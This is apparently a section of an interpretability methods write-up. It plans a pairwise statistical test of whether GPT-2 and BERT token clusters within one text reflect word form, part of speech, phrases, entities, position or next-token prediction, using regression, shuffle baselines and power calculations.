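A test for one text has to start from pairs, because most words in a short text occur once or twice and a cluster has only four or five members. For each pair, we can record whether the two tokens share a cluster and how they are related. Six relations could explain why they share one:

| Relation | Pair from the example sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same word form | The two "banks" | Strongest in early layers, and present even with random weights |
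| Same part of speech | "Raised" and "flooded" | Holds between different words that are far apart, mainly from the middle layers upward |
| Same phrase | "The" and "river" | Neighbours within a phrase cluster more often than neighbours on either side of its edge |
| Same entity or topic | "River" and the last "bank" | Holds across parts of speech, as between a name and a later pronoun |
| Nearby position | "Fees" and "after" | Weakens steadily with distance and ignores phrase edges |
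| Similar next-token prediction | "Fees" and the last "bank" | Strengthens towards the last layer of GPT-2, even between unrelated words |

The expected differences between layers come from earlier work on corpus clusters and may not hold within a single text. Bau Lab's *Transformer Stages* summarises research that divides language models into four stages, from joining word pieces to producing the output probabilities. If this is right, averaging over all layers could hide a relation that matters in only one stage. *Beyond Linear Concepts* makes a similar assumption in its naming prompt, which instructs the judge to treat predicted tokens as secondary evidence in early layers. The pairwise test would measure the differences between layers instead of assuming them.

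Research on classifiers gives another reason to expect clusters based on prediction. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) describes neural collapse, in which the top-layer vectors for each class collapse to the class mean. For GPT-2 the classes are next tokens, so the vectors of two tokens followed by the same token should end up close together. But the standard conditions for collapse include equally common classes, noise-free labels and no more classes than dimensions. In GPT-2's case, some tokens are much more common than others, most contexts allow several continuations, and there are far more possible next tokens than dimensions, so we should expect partial collapse at most.

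### Categories and phrases pull in different directions

Sharing a part of speech and belonging to the same phrase are both grammatical relations, but they usually connect different pairs of tokens. The sentence "The bank raised fees after the river flooded the bank." has 11 tokens, which form 55 pairs. Ten pairs share a part of speech: three pairs of determiners, six of nouns and one of verbs. Three pairs belong to the same short noun phrase ("The bank", "the river" and "the bank"), and none of them is among those ten.

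Suppose a model clusters the sentence's tokens perfectly by phrase. Those clusters have an adjusted Rand index of about −0.09 against parts of speech, slightly worse than chance. A researcher who tested only parts of speech would conclude that the clusters were unrelated to grammar.

A clustering can't satisfy both relations either. If "the" is grouped with "river" because they form a phrase, and with the other determiners because they share a part of speech, then "river" is in a cluster with all three determiners. The other nouns belong in that cluster too, because they share a part of speech with "river". The cluster then has seven tokens, and 9 of its 21 pairs share neither a phrase nor a part of speech.

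Phrases also nest. For example, "the river" is part of the longer phrase "after the river flooded the bank". The main analysis should use short phrases that don't overlap, and a second analysis can use the number of steps between two words in the parse tree.

### Preparing the texts and activations

The texts should come from a treebank, a collection in which people have marked or checked the grammatical structure of each sentence. The treebank should contain whole documents and mark which expressions refer to the same person or thing. GUM, Georgetown University's corpus of English in many genres, has both kinds of annotation. The July series used well-known passages from works such as the *Iliad*, which a model may have partly memorised, so less famous texts would be safer.

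Treebanks and language models split words differently. A treebank may divide "don't" into "do" and "n't", while a model's tokenizer divides it into "don" and "'t". The researcher can match the two by character position and leave out words whose boundaries don't line up. If the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the last piece should represent it. The model's input must still include every piece and the start-of-text marker, but not all of them have to be clustered.

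Testing phrases in both GPT-2 and BERT matters because information moves between words differently in the two models. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the activations for "the" and "river" can become similar only if "river" takes in information from "the" or if the activation for "the" already encodes that a noun is likely to follow. In BERT, each word can affect the other.

Another comparison tests whether nearby tokens cluster because of position vectors. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token at the start, so neighbours are slightly similar before any attention. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and add no position vector to the residual stream. If nearby tokens cluster just as strongly in such a model, the position vectors are not the cause. Kobayashi and colleagues clustered keys before this rotation, so position could not directly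 make two of them similar.

The researcher then clusters each text at every layer, using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of two so that the results can be compared with July's. The standardisation should use means and standard deviations from a separate set of texts, since 450 tokens give noisy estimates. The researcher should leave out layers where the tokens have collapsed almost to a point, because rounding errors determine the clusters there.

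*Part 1* applies this exclusion when the effective rank is below 2. But a few very long vectors can dominate the rank as *Part 1* calculates it, so the check could wrongly exclude GPT-2 small. Calculating the rank from the vectors used for clustering avoids this.

### One model for all the relations

If HDBSCAN puts half the tokens of a 450-token text into 50 clusters, 25 with four tokens and 25 with five, the clusters contain 25 × 6 + 25 × 10 = 400 pairs of tokens. That is 0.4% of the text's 450 × 449 / 2 = 101,025 pairs.

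Each relation needs an estimate that takes the others into account. Consider only the 225 clustered tokens, which form 25,200 pairs. Suppose 1% of these pairs share a word form and 12% share a part of speech, including all the pairs that share a word form. Suppose also that pairs with the same word form share a cluster 10% of the time and all other pairs 1.5% of the time, whatever their parts of speech. This gives:

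| Pairs of clustered tokens | Number | In the same cluster | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word form | 252 | 25 | 10% |
| Same part of speech, different word form | 2,772 | 42 | 1.5% |
| Different part of speech | 22,176 | 333 | 1.5% |

When all pairs are pooled, those with the same part of speech share a cluster 2.2% of the time, nearly 1.5 times the rate for other pairs. But in this example repeated words produce the whole difference, and part of speech has no effect of its own.

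A logistic regression can separate the relations when there are many of them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁·form + b₂·category + b₃·phrase + b₄·entity + b₅·prediction + b₆·start + g(distance)

Here p is the probability that two tokens share a cluster. "Form", "category", "phrase" and "entity" are each 1 if the pair has that relation and 0 if not. A coefficient of 0.69 means that the relation doubles the odds, p / (1 − p), when everything else stays the same. The constant a varies by text because some texts form more clusters than others.

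"Start" is the cosine similarity of the two tokens' starting vectors, which are often already similar for words with the same part of speech.

The term g(distance) should have a separate value for each distance up to about ten words, and one for each wider band beyond that. A straight line would be too crude, since members of a phrase are nearly always a few words apart. With separate values, the phrase coefficient depends on comparisons between word pairs that are the same distance apart, such as "the river", which is within a phrase, and "river flooded", which crosses a phrase boundary.

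"Prediction" measures how much the model's next-token distributions at the two positions overlap. For each possible next token, we take the smaller of its two probabilities, then add these up. If one distribution gives "the" 50%, "a" 30% and "his" 20%, and the other gives "the" 40%, "a" 10% and "water" 50%, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A second measure, closer to neural collapse, is whether the same token follows both positions in the actual text.

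This term needs care because similar predictions may result from grammar, as when two tokens are both grammatical subjects. If we hold predictions fixed, the effect of part of speech may shrink even though grammar is the reason the tokens cluster. The researcher should fit the model with and without this term and report both results. A strong effect of prediction would be unsurprising in GPT-2's last layer but more interesting many layers earlier.

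Topic is the hardest relation to measure, because a text usually has only one. An additional experiment could alternate paragraphs from two articles, one about rivers and the other about banking, so that tokens from the same article share a topic even when a paragraph from the other article separates them. *Part 1* includes a text of two unrelated sentences, but its tokens that share a topic are also close together.

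### Shuffles

Token pairs are not independent. If "river" and "bank" share a cluster, and "bank" and "shore" do too, then "river" and "shore" must as well. The standard errors from an ordinary logistic regression would therefore be far too small, so shuffling provides a better baseline.

The simplest shuffle moves the cluster labels at random among the tokens of a text. It preserves the size of every cluster and the number of unclustered tokens, but it also separates repeats of the same word that were clustered together, so it is too weak a baseline.

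A stricter shuffle swaps cluster labels only between occurrences of the same word, so every cluster keeps its size and its list of word forms. Suppose a text contains 25 occurrences of "the", and ten of them are in the same cluster as their own noun. If those ten are in ten different clusters and the other 15 are unclustered, each of the ten nouns has a 1 in 25 chance of sharing a cluster with its own "the" after shuffling, so we expect 0.4 matches. The ten observed matches are then strong evidence that particular determiners go with particular nouns. But if all 25 are in one large cluster with ten of the nouns, shuffling changes nothing, and the ten matches are no evidence of this.

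This shuffle can't test parts of speech well, because few words in a short text appear as both a noun and a verb. We can instead shuffle tags between whole words. If we shuffle only between words that occur equally often, the number of tokens with each tag stays the same.

Even the stricter shuffle can't rule out that tokens in the same phrase cluster only because they are close together, as "the" is to its noun. The researcher can also slide the phrase boundaries along the text by a random number of words, wrapping around at the end. The displaced phrases still group neighbouring tokens and keep their lengths, but their boundaries are in the wrong places. If the clusters follow phrases, the real boundaries should fit them better than the displaced ones.

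### How many texts

A single text has 101,025 pairs, but very few of them can show whether phrases affect clustering. Suppose the text consists of 150 three-word phrases, so that 450 pairs fall within a phrase. With 0.4% of all pairs sharing a cluster, we would expect about 1.8 of those 450 to share one by chance. If being in the same phrase doubled the rate, we would expect about 3.6, and one text could easily produce either number by luck.

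The text should therefore be the unit of evidence, so that one odd document with hundreds of clustered pairs counts as one observation. For each text, we subtract the average count after shuffling from the actual count, then test whether the mean difference across texts is above zero. For the regression, we resample whole texts, refit the model each time and measure how much the coefficients vary.

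The test needs more texts if the difference varies more from text to text. The figures below assume a standard deviation of 3 pairs and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The last column applies a strict correction for testing six relations at each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers.

| Effect of sharing a phrase | Extra pairs per text | Texts for one planned test | Texts for 216 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
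| Doubles the rate | 1.8 | About 20 | About 60 |
| Raises the rate by a fifth | 0.36 | About 550 | About 1,450 |

A pilot study should replace the assumed standard deviation with a measured one. Even without that measurement, the July series' eight passages are clearly too few to detect any but very large effects. At 450 words each, 1,450 texts contain about 650,000 words, roughly the size of the hand-analysed collections that Houghton and colleagues used.

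Large clusters can distort the counts. One cluster of 30 tokens contains 435 pairs, more than the 50 small clusters put together. To check for this distortion, the researcher can divide each pair's weight by one less than the size of its cluster, so that every clustered token has the same total weight.

### Unclustered tokens

HDBSCAN gives all unclustered tokens the same label. Treating that label as a cluster would wrongly add 25,200 same-cluster pairs from the 225 unclustered tokens to the 400 real pairs.

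Counting every pair with an unclustered token as "not in the same cluster" is better, but it mixes up whether tokens are clustered at all with whether clustered tokens share a cluster. Suppose 70% of nouns are in clusters, compared with 50% of all tokens. Both tokens are clustered in 49% of noun pairs and about 25% of random pairs. Noun pairs would therefore share a cluster about twice as often as random pairs, even if HDBSCAN assigned clustered tokens to clusters at random.

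The main regression should therefore include only pairs in which both tokens are clustered, and its shuffles should leave unclustered tokens in place. A separate regression can test whether part of speech, frequency and position predict which tokens join a cluster. This matters because unclustered tokens receive most of the attention in GPT-2 Large. Repeating the main test with k-means, which assigns every token to a cluster, would show whether the conclusions depend on excluding the half of the tokens that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered.

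### Many layers, many relations

With 216 tests at the usual 5% level, we would expect about 11 positive results by chance. Dividing the threshold by 216 prevents this, but it is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers have very similar clusters.

Shuffling can account for that similarity. The researcher shuffles each text's annotations, uses the same shuffled annotations at every layer, and repeats this a thousand times. The researcher then puts the actual and shuffled effects on a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations above the shuffled average, and records the largest effect among all layers and relations in each repetition. An actual effect counts only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. If the researcher also tests individual parts of speech, such as nouns and determiners, each maximum must include their effects too.

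Choosing a few hypotheses in advance reduces the number of tests. For example, averaging the layers within the early, middle and late thirds reduces the 216 tests to 18. Another option is to explore freely in half the texts, then test only the most promising layers and relations in the other half.

### Results that would count against a role

The researcher should also run the same procedure on models with random weights and on artificial clusters with a known cause. For example, the researcher can build clusters that match phrases exactly, then reassign most of their tokens at random. If the regression fails to detect the remaining link to phrases, a negative result for a real model is weak evidence.

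| Proposed role | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | Differently spelled words with the same part of speech cluster no more often than other pairs |
| Phrase | Neighbours on either side of a phrase edge cluster as often as neighbours inside a phrase |
| Entity | A name clusters with pronouns for other people as often as with pronouns for the same person, at equal distances |
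| Topic | Tokens from alternating articles cluster no more often within an article than between articles |
| Any learned role | A model with random weights shows an equally large effect |

If the effect of part of speech disappears when the regression includes the starting vectors, the negative result is more limited, because the clusters would still be grammatical. The layers would only have preserved a similarity already present in the starting vectors. If an effect appears with HDBSCAN but not with k-means, it may be real but limited to dense groups, so it would not support a claim about the whole text.

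A result close to zero counts against a role only if the estimate is precise. If sharing a phrase multiplies the odds by between 0.95 and 1.1, any effect is small. If the range is 0.5 to 3, the clusters may follow phrases strongly or not at all, and the study needs more texts. Even a large, precise effect would only show what the tokens in a cluster have in common. Patching would still be needed to test whether later layers use it.
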